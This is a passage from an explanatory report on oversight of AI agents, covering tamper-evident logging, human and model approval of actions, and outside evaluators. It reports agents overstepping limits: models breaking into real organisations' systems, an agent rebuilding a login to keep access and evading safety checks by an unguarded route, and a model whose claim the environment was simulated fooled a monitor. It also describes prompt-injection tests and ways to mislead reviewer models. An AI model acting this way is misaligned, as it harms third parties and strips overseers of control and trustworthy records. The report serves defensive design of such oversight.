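The change alters the third hash and also the fourth, even though the fourth entry is the same. But a forger who can edit the file can also replace the old hashes with the new ones, which makes the chain consistent again. An inspector can detect the forgery only if somebody has kept a copy of the original final value, 263, where the forger can't change it. This copy is called a commitment, because it commits the logger to everything recorded up to that point.

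The toy function is weak because the forger can restore the final hash to 263 by also changing the last entry to "sends 117 emails". With a real function such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, nobody knows a practical way to find such a replacement.

The commitments can go to an auditor, a regulator or a newspaper. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes putting them on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. This may be useful when several companies' agents work together and none trusts another to keep the record. For one company, an hourly message to its auditor is much simpler and leaves at most the last hour of entries open to undetected changes.

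### Keys that change with every entry

A machine that is often offline can't send commitments every hour. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), designed a log for such machines. At the start, the logging machine shares a secret key *A*(0) with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it then does the following:

1. It derives an encryption key from the current secret key and the type of entry, and encrypts the entry.
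2. It adds the encrypted entry to a hash chain.
3. It uses the secret key to calculate a tag for the new hash. Only someone with that key can produce a valid tag.
4. It calculates the next key, *A*(*j* + 1) = *H*(*A*(*j*)), and permanently deletes the old one.

If an attacker takes over the machine after entry 500, he finds key 501, but he can't work backwards to key 500, because hash functions are practical to calculate in only one direction. So he can't read the earlier entries or forge replacements for them. The trusted machine knows *A*(0), so it can calculate every key and check the whole log when it next receives it.

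From entry 501 onwards, the attacker can write whatever he likes. He can also delete entries. The trusted machine can detect this but can't reverse it. Schneier and Kelsey point out that only hardware that can't overwrite data, such as a printer or a write-once disc, prevents deletion. Cutting off the end of a log is particularly simple because the remaining entries are all genuine. Some later systems store their tags unencrypted next to the entries. Zhao and colleagues show that an attacker can then delete the latest entries and restore an older tag to hide the deletion. Nitro encrypts its stored tags for this reason.

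Schneier and Kelsey say that their method is unnecessary where a fast, reliable connection is always available, because the logging machine can send each entry to the trusted machine as it is written. An office agent normally has such a connection, so its company should have it send each entry immediately. Their method of changing keys is better suited to a vehicle that loses its signal, or to brief outages of the office network.

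### Proving one entry among a million

To check one entry against the latest commitment, an inspector with a hash chain needs the hash of every entry after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, avoid this by arranging the hashes in a tree. With the same four entries, the logger proceeds as follows:

1. It hashes each entry separately, giving *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and *a*₄.
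2. It hashes them in pairs, giving *b*₁ = *H*(*a*₁, *a*₂) and *b*₂ = *H*(*a*₃, *a*₄).
3. It hashes the pair of results, giving the root *r* = *H*(*b*₁, *b*₂), and sends *r* to the auditor as its commitment.

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the logger supplies that entry, *a*₄ and *b*₁. The inspector hashes the entry to get *a*₃, combines *a*₃ with *a*₄ to get *b*₂, combines *b*₁ with *b*₂, and compares the result with *r*. The proof requires two hashes from the logger, and the inspector never sees the other three entries. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* describes the same four-record tree as used in Trillian, a program for keeping verifiable logs.

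Each time the log doubles in size, the tree gains one level and the proof gains one hash. A million entries need 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the proof contains about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The hash chain would need half a million hashes on average, or 16 MB.

Crosby and Wallach tested their design on a log of 80 million events. A proof for a randomly chosen event took about 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain. The proof is larger than one hash for each of the tree's 27 levels, partly because it also covers the path to the latest entry and so can contain two hashes per level. The program processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware produced the digital signatures. The example agent writes two entries for each of its 60 actions a minute, so even the slower speed would be enough for 875 such agents.

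The company can also use the tree to prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged. Without this proof, a dishonest company could go back to an old version of the log and continue from there. A dishonest company could also show one version to the regulator and another to the auditor, each with a valid root. To catch this, overseers must compare the roots they receive, or the company must publish one root for everybody.

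A hash chain is simpler than a hash tree and is enough when a single overseer receives every entry. A tree is better when outsiders need to check a few entries without seeing the rest, such as when a customer disputes what the agent did with her record.

### When an intact log misleads

These methods prove that nobody has changed an entry since the logger committed to it, but the entry may have been false when the logger wrote it. In a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey himself wrote that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". For an AI agent, the enforcement point handles both the tool call and the decision, so it can reliably record them, but it can't confirm the agent's reasons.

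Anthropic found that a model's reasoning can mislead an automated monitor. It tested a monitor on the record of an incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

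The reasoning is still worth keeping, though. In another incident, the same monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model hadn't identified it in its reasoning. One solution is to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and have a person look at the cases where the results differ.

A log can also be intact but incomplete. Under heavy load, the existing systems that Zhao and colleagues tested lost between 31% and 98% of events, while Nitro lost almost none. These systems record every request that programs make to the operating system. An agent makes far fewer tool calls, so a log of only those calls is unlikely to lose events in this way. But if the agent runs a program, that log may show only the command that started it.

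Comparing independent records helps find missing entries. If the database recorded 412 changes on Tuesday and the agent's log contains 409, someone should look for the other three. Knight Capital had no such check on its router.

Even a complete and accurate log is useless if nobody reads it. Crosby and Wallach similarly point out that nobody can detect tampering in a log that no one examines. If the logger knows which commitments the auditors will skip, it can freely change the entries those commitments cover, so random checks are much better than a fixed schedule.

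### Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely within about 20 minutes. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and nobody pulled its circuit breaker in time to stop it recording on the ground. When a maintenance team came for the recorder, it had already recorded over the accident, so the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had no cockpit audio of the emergency. It did have measurements such as speed and altitude, because a separate flight data recorder keeps 25 hours of data.

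The NTSB recommended 25-hour cockpit voice recorders in 2018. In May 2024, Congress required them on US airliners, and existing aircraft must be refitted by May 2030. Longer recordings capture more of the pilots' private conversation. US law partly protects their privacy by forbidding the NTSB to publish the audio, although the agency can release a transcript of the relevant parts.

A longer recording gives people more time to remember to save it. A company with an AI agent can make saving automatic by having the trigger for the restricted state also stop the deletion of old logs, so nobody has to remember to do it during an emergency. This has little downside, even if the trigger was a false alarm.

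Investigators also found a gap in the evidence that no recorder could have filled. In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory opened the panel to repair some rivets, and the aircraft left the factory without the four bolts that held the panel in place. Boeing could find no record of that work, and newer footage had overwritten its security video. An enforcement point that blocks each action until it is logged prevents this kind of omission for the actions that go through it.

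### Anthropic's searches of its transcripts

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model might have reached the internet. The search began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

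Anthropic's first search for runs with internet access missed a batch of transcripts. It had used AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, when it found more connected runs while collecting files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. One of these runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that METR is now investigating this incident as well.

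Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to security. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

| Search | Transcripts | Result |
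| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2026 | About 141,000 | Three incidents |
| August 2026 | The missed batch | A fourth incident, from January |
| Later search | About 481 million, with 9.2 million reviewed by Claude | The same four incidents |

Anthropic had little choice but to have a model read the transcripts, because reviewing all 9.2 million at five minutes each would take more than 400 people a full year. The search found the four known incidents again, but this is fairly weak evidence that it would have found unknown ones. A search that catches half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar one. The result makes a large number of similar break-ins unlikely, but one or two more could easily have been missed.

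The models' prompts included a statement that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew that this was false. If each transcript had included the result of a connection test, staff doing the first search could probably have found every connected run with one database query. Logs should therefore take their record of an agent's permissions from the systems that enforce them, not from the agent's instructions. Anthropic concludes that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

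The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few other developers could run such a search. But a company with a handful of agents has far fewer transcripts, and its staff could read a random sample every week.

### Privacy, cost and secrets

Storing the logs will cost the company far less than searching and protecting them. If each action adds 5 KB of text, the example agent produces about 430 MB a day when it works around the clock, or 80 GB in six months. Cloud storage typically costs two cents per gigabyte per month, so keeping all of it costs less than $2 a month. Saving the agent's whole context with each action, at perhaps 400 KB, would raise this to about $130 a month.

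Privacy is a stronger reason to log less. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain the whole task, the agent's reasoning, personal data it retrieved and details of its access tokens, which makes the log a valuable target. An intruder who steals the example agent's log gets a copy of much of the customer database and can see which records interested the company. But Microsoft notes that common privacy measures such as minimal logging and short retention also remove evidence investigators need, and advises companies to resolve this conflict before an incident.

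A company can record full inputs all the time, encrypt them, and delete them after a few months unless an incident has stopped the deletion. This is a better compromise than recording fewer details in normal operation and more in the restricted state, because the most important evidence often dates from before the trigger. In the example, the engineer most needs the email with the hidden instructions, which the agent read while everything still seemed normal. Once full inputs are recorded and encrypted, the choice of who holds the keys matters more than the choice of what to record.

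The designs described earlier also help with privacy. In Schneier and Kelsey's log, the encryption key depends on the type of entry, so a company can give an overseer the keys for tool calls but not those for customers' messages. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets a company delete old entries under an agreed rule and still prove that it deleted nothing else. But the hash of a deleted entry remains, and someone could work out a short entry, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility until one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it and deleting that value along with the entry.

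Secrets need stricter treatment, because investigators almost never need them. The log should identify the credential that the agent used without containing it. The logger has to remove secrets before it hashes the entry, since removing them afterwards would look like tampering. A scanner can automatically remove secrets in known formats, but it will miss some secrets, especially if the agent disguises a credential, as OpenAI's model did. The agent should also not have permission to read its own log. PocketOS's agent found a token in an unrelated file, and it would be even easier to find one in a log full of old tokens.

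### Duties to log and report

The European Union has the most detailed rules on logging, though most don't apply yet. US states have so far concentrated on reporting.

| Law | Duty | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 19 | Providers keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
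| Article 26 | Deployers (organisations that use the system) do the same, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities | The same dates |
| Article 73 | Providers report serious incidents within 15 days at most | In practice, probably the same dates |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 1 January 2026 |
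| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Article 12 lists the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 requires logs to be tamper-evident. The six-month minimum for keeping logs also looks short. Anthropic found its January incident in August, by which time a company that kept logs for exactly six months would have deleted the relevant ones.

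Article 73 shortens the deadline to ten days if someone has died, and to two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Restricting the agent without changing its model or memory fits this rule well, but retraining the model or wiping its memory probably would not. The Digital Omnibus did not list Article 73 among the provisions it postponed, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed.

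Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, companies that sign the code report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep the documentation for at least five years.

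SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. For example, it includes loss of control of a model only if this causes death or injury. Break-ins like those that Anthropic found, which injured nobody, would probably fall outside that part of the law, although a regulator would want such warnings. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifies what an agent's log must contain.

The Next Web observes that reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. A company that keeps poor logs, or never reads them, will learn of fewer incidents and have less to report. The EU's logging rules will partly fix this problem, but only for high-risk systems. Overseers could reduce it further by choosing a random sample of logs to inspect themselves, using commitments they already hold. A company could then no longer decide alone which part of a recording overseers see, as Cruise did with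 its video.

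## Requiring outside approval

Logs help overseers find a harmful action after the agent has taken it. For irreversible actions that the company still needs, such as sending email, the restricted state can require prior approval from someone other than the agent. This protects the company only if the approver sees the exact action the agent is about to take and the system then performs only that action.

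### One approval, from request to execution

Suppose that the restricted agent wants to send an email, which it describes as "the invoice the customer asked for". The email does contain the invoice. But the agent is still following an attacker's instructions, so it has also added a hidden copy to an unknown address and a second attachment with 4,000 customer records. The approval should work as follows:

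1. The agent submits the whole email, including hidden recipients and attachments. The enforcement point stores a copy that the agent can't change and calculates its hash.
2. The enforcement point builds the approver's screen from the stored copy. It lists both recipients, shows both attachments and adds facts from its own records, such as that nobody at the company has ever written to the second address.
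3. It sends the request through a separate channel, here an app on the approver's phone. The agent handles the company's email, so it could forge or answer a request sent that way.
4. The approver proves her identity with a hardware key. The enforcement point checks that she may approve emails and that she did not start the agent's session herself.
5. If she approves, the enforcement point records her name, the hash and an expiry time 15 minutes away. The approval is valid for one use.
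6. Just before sending, the enforcement point recalculates the hash and checks that the approval is still valid and unused. If anything has changed, the approval is void and the agent has to ask again.
7. It sends the stored copy itself, marks the approval as used and logs the result.

In this case, the approver notices the hidden recipient and refuses. Leaving out any one of the safeguards creates a different problem:

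| Missing safeguard | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The exact action on the screen | The approver reads "invoice" and releases 4,000 customer records |
| A separate channel | The agent answers its own request from a mailbox it controls |
| An identity check | The person who set the task approves it, or a stranger with her phone does |
| Binding to the action | The agent gets a harmless email approved, then swaps the attachment |
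| An expiry time | Monday's approval releases a payment reminder on Thursday, after the customer has paid |
| Single use | The agent sends the same email 500 times |

An approver who sees only the agent's summary is judging how well the agent describes the action, not the action itself. Claude Code uses a model to block some of the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's messages before this model evaluates an action, because the agent might argue, for instance, that the user had implicitly agreed to it. When Anthropic tried including those messages and the output of the agent's tools, the blocking model did worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted. An agent could probably persuade a human approver in the same way. The approver may still need the agent's reason for an unusual request, but should read it after looking at the action.

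An early test at Microsoft shows why the approval channel matters. An agent's short-lived access token for the code-hosting site GitHub had expired. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it, then saved the new tokens for later use. The researcher had consented, but the agent had written the request, and the consent gave it lasting access instead of permission for one action.

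An approval should cover specific contents, not just a name. If the engineer approves deploying "the latest version" and the agent adds code ten minutes later, the approval would cover code the engineer never reviewed. Tying the approval to a hash of the contents prevents this for emails and code. For a deletion, the enforcement point also has to record the state of the target, such as the number of records in a table, and void the approval if that state changes. Out-of-date evidence, such as an old health check, should void an approval too. Microsoft found that an outside tool server could quietly extend what its tools did after it was connected, which is a good reason to tie approvals to a tool's version.

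Every route to the action has to require approval. When Microsoft's agent released a virtual machine without finishing its safety checks, it used a path that the approval policy did not cover. Microsoft has since closed another gap that let the agent use one tool to take an action blocked in another tool.

### The two-person rule and breaking the glass

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to agree before a sensitive action is taken. The best-known example is a nuclear missile crew, in which two officers must turn keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both. NIST calls this dual authorisation in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. It suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, and asks organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals where safety depends on an immediate response.

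The catalogue has one version of the control for deleting backups and another for moving or deleting audit records. Both suit a restricted state, because the company needs the backups to repair the damage and the records to understand it. If Railway had required two people to approve any call that removes backups, PocketOS's agent could not have removed them with one call alone.

Requiring a second person's approval works best against a dishonest insider, who then needs an accomplice. It fails if one person controls both accounts, or if a manager tells a junior colleague to approve. An AI agent and the user who gave it the task don't count as two people either, because the agent's agreement adds no independent check.

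Break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, lets one person skip a required approval in an emergency. Hospitals use it so that a doctor can open the record of an unconscious patient who is not on her patient list. Suppose that at 3 a.m. the example company is holding emails from its agent, including warnings to 200 customers that somebody has stolen their passwords. Releasing a batch that large requires two approvals, and the second approver is asleep. The engineer uses break-glass access, gives her reason and releases only that batch. The system immediately alerts two other people and ends her extra access after 30 minutes. The next day, somebody who was not involved checks the log against her reason.

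Whether an engineer should wait for a second approver depends on what mistakes the approver would catch. If one emergency request in a hundred is a mistake that only the approver would notice, and such a mistake costs $500,000, skipping approval costs $5,000 on average. The engineer should use the break-glass procedure whenever waiting would cost more than that. She should not be able to use it to delete logs or backups, because the later review depends on the logs and few emergencies require destroying a backup. The agent should have no access to the procedure.

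Break-glass access differs from an ordinary back door because reviewers check each use. If staff use it 40 times a week, reviewers will soon approve every case out of habit. Frequent use usually means the normal approval is too slow or too few people can give it, and the company should fix that.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But reviewers tend to find the same requests difficult. If each misses a request with probability *p* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the probability that both miss it is

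*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The second term is the covariance of their errors, which is zero when the errors are independent. With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Both reviewers miss |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 10% |

If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second will miss 55% of the requests that the first missed. Both will therefore miss 5.5% of harmful requests, slightly more than a single reviewer who misses 5%, so training one person well may help more than adding another.

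Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if they never speak to each other. Suppose that half of all harmful requests are obvious, and each reviewer always catches them, while the other half are subtle, and each reviewer misses 20%. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, but both miss 2%, twice the 1% given by multiplying their overall miss rates. An attacker who knows this will send only subtle requests, and both reviewers will miss 4% of them.

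Reviewers who work together usually do worse than independent reviewers would, because the second sees the first one's approval and relaxes. The enforcement point can hide each decision until both are in. It can also give the reviewers different evidence, so that one reads the email while the other checks the recipient's history. Requiring both to approve also blocks more harmless requests. If each reviewer independently refuses 2% of them, the pair refuses almost 4%.

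In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, described earlier, the testers missed 910 of the dangerous commands and the blocking model missed 116. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands, but they both missed 110. The testers caught only 6 of the model's 116 misses, so adding them to the model would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. More attentive reviewers would catch more, but a tired person checking a model's work may catch almost nothing that the model missed.

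### Approval fatigue

Doctors who prescribe by computer receive warnings about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations of drugs. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so a high override rate need not mean carelessness. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians had overridden 52.6% of about 157,000 alerts. They judged roughly half of a sample of those overrides to be appropriate, including 92% of the overrides of allergy alerts but only 12% of those of alerts about patients' kidney function. Clinicians may have learned to ignore the other alerts because they were right to ignore most of the allergy alerts.

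Users of Claude Code approve even more readily. Anthropic, which makes the product, reports that they approved 93% of permission prompts in an earlier count and 97% in August 2026. These rates prove little, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were harmful. The testers' responses are better evidence, because Anthropic had planted a command it knew was dangerous.

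A company can use the same method on its own approvers by occasionally inserting a harmful request and counting how many approve it. The enforcement point must refuse the planted action even if they approve it. The company can then measure *p*, and the approvers have a reason to keep reading requests.

Too many requests can also lead people to remove the approval step. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and most of these users had rules broad enough to let nearly any command through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the approval prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar habit among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority had allowed every command that begins with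 "python", which is enough to run any Python program. In a restricted state, the person using the agent should not be able to create such rules.

Approvers need enough time to check each request. In an illustrative sample of OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. At 60 actions a minute, the example agent would produce about 260 requests an hour, leaving one approver 14 seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, the approver can do 30 an hour, and probably can't keep that up all day. The restricted state should therefore block most risky actions and require approval only for the few that the company can't do without.

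People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts, though many of those plan rejections probably concern quality and not safety. But Microsoft points out that approving only a plan leaves every later step unchecked. A company could have a person approve the plan and have the enforcement point refuse any action outside it. This works if the plan names exact targets, because a plan such as "Tidy up the customer table" is too vague to enforce.

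### Approval by a second model

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer a second model as the approver. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox where it can edit certain files and run local commands. For actions outside the sandbox, a separate agent called Auto-review approves or refuses each request based on its content, the user's intentions and the likely damage. In Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, the approver is the blocking model described earlier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The figures in this table come from each company's tests of its own product.

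| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model reviews | Requests to act outside the sandbox | Shell commands, web requests and most other actions with outside effects |
| What it doesn't review | Anything inside the sandbox | Reading files, editing files inside the project, and actions that narrow user rules allow |
| Harmful actions missed | 9.7% of synthetic cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 17% of 52 real cases of the same kind |
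| Harmless actions blocked | Up to 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls |

The test sets are too different to show which reviewer is better. The 0.9% is an upper limit on Auto-review's false blocks, because users approve some requests that they should refuse. Trębacz and colleagues also tested Auto-review on synthetic prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in what the agent reads. They report that it caught 99.3% of cases in three categories, but 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and data tampering. They argue that the rate fell mostly because the missed cases were not serious.

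Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review, using 72 prompt-injection scenarios run ten times each. According to Anthropic, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. That result is weak evidence for auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer. Auto-review made more difference in this test, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

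In a two-week test of auto mode by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, synthetic attacks got past the reviewer model 12% of the time before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of harmful actions across 128 ambiguous scenarios. Many of those actions were edits to project files, which the reviewer model never checks. Ambiguous requests should produce more misses than ordinary use, so 81% is a poor estimate of everyday risk, but incidents are often ambiguous too.

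In the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer's most common error was to conclude wrongly that the user had agreed to an action, even though it usually recognised the danger. A user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer would take this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. In a restricted state, the company can avoid the problem by accepting only consent to one exact action.

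Each reviewer comes from the same developer as the agent it checks, so it may share the agent's blind spots. Vaughan (2026) makes this point about Codex on his blog. He cites a study of 248,641 proposed code changes on GitHub, in which AI reviewers wrote fewer comments on code from their own product than on code from others. This is a reason for caution, although fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed errors. Anthropic partly avoids shared errors by withholding the tools' output from its reviewer. If a malicious web page fools the agent, the reviewer sees only the resulting command. But without the tools' output, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found a target in a real record or made it up.

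A reviewing model also has limits that better accuracy would not remove. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since it could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox. They also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems. The example company could sensibly have a model from a different developer check every request first, then have a person decide on any irreversible request that passes.

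### Who should approve

The people who know the most about an action are usually the least independent of the people who want it done. The waiting times in this table are rough guesses.

| Approver | Independence | Knowledge | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A colleague | Low: she often has the same manager and deadline | High | Minutes |
| A separate team, such as security | Moderate: it has the same employer but other goals | Moderate | Hours |
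| An outside evaluator | Fairly high, unless the company chooses and pays it | High for AI models, low for the company's own business | Days |
| A regulator | High | Depends heavily on what the company discloses | Weeks |

A colleague is the right person to approve a single email, because she can recognise a strange recipient and a mistake would do limited harm. A separate team should approve restoring the agent's write access, since the colleague's department may badly want the agent back. An outside evaluator or a regulator makes sense when a mistake could harm many people outside the company and the decision can wait. Regulators can have the power to stop a system. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits, but only after it had seen the full video, so an independent approver needs her own access to the logs.

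### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The terms the two companies have announced let evaluators inspect, test and publish, but not approve or stop a training run, a release or a restart after an incident. The White House accord that six companies signed that month doesn't give evaluators that power either. It contains a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

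Anthropic has given the most access so far. Six employees of METR have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

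METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. As a result, readers can't check much of METR's reasoning.

Some evaluators instead need approval from the company whose models they evaluate. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's consent to publish its review. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic says it requires this consent of new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company.

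OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Transluce, a research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

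The terms are narrower than Altman's pledge. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee who is not on an approved list. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It may do so, but an assessor that needs permission to question employees is in a weak position to withhold its approval.

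Evaluators are also less independent when the company they evaluate chooses and pays them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But the first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, which it pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company they do other significant business with. This dependence matters even more for an approver than for an inspector, because a company can replace an approver who refuses too often.

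Evaluators can influence a company without having a veto. NPR reports that METR's findings about Anthropic led to calls for new regulation within weeks. But public pressure works too slowly to stop a particular action, and it depends on what the evaluator is allowed to publish. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risks, much as the US aviation regulator can ground unsafe aircraft. Today, an evaluator who finds such a risk can warn the company and, subject to redactions, the public, but the company decides whether to stop.

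## Time limits and the return to normal operation

An approver may be asleep, and an engineer may lose her connection to the agent she is trying to restrict. A company therefore has to decide in advance what its agent may do if nobody acts. It can set time limits, and for each one it has to choose whether the agent stops or resumes when the time runs out.

### When nobody answers

| What the limit applies to | Example | When time runs out |
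| --- | --- | --- |
| A permission | The agent may read customer records for five minutes | Reading stops, unless somebody has renewed the permission |
| An unanswered alarm | The engineer has five minutes to respond | The enforcement point restricts the agent |
| The restriction itself | The agent is read-only for two hours | The agent stays read-only, and a more senior person decides what happens next |

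The agent does not gain an ability in any of these cases because time has passed. An engineer's silence may mean that she looked at the alarm and found nothing wrong, but it may also mean that she is ill or that the agent deleted the message alerting her. UN Regulation 157, described earlier, follows the same principle by requiring a car to stop itself if its driver doesn't respond.

How long the enforcement point should wait for an engineer to answer an alarm before restricting the agent depends on the costs of waiting and of the restriction. Suppose that the restriction costs $500 in disruption, one alarm in a hundred is real, and a real incident costs $10,000 a minute. Waiting then costs an average of $100 a minute, which reaches the cost of the restriction after five minutes. If one alarm in ten is real, it does so after 30 seconds. If the enforcement point restricts the agent when the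 two costs are equal, the expected cost is at most twice what the company would have paid had it known when the engineer would answer. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must decide when to stop renting skis and buy them without knowing how many days she will ski. The calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily, but a deletion does its harm at once. The enforcement point should therefore block irreversible actions as soon as the alarm sounds and use the timer only for other actions.

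A restriction that ends automatically can be dangerous because the problem that prompted it may remain. If an attacker has planted an instruction in an AI agent's memory, waiting two hours won't remove it. But a restriction with no time limit tends to become permanent, and staff forget why it began and find ways around it. When the limit is reached, a person should therefore have to decide whether to lift or extend the restriction. An engineer might be allowed to restrict the agent for two hours on her own authority and her manager for a day, with a formal review before the restriction passes the two weeks that NIST's guide allows for a temporary workaround. Automatic resumption makes more sense where the problem usually fades without a repair, as with an overloaded server, or where the restricted service protects people.

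### Leases

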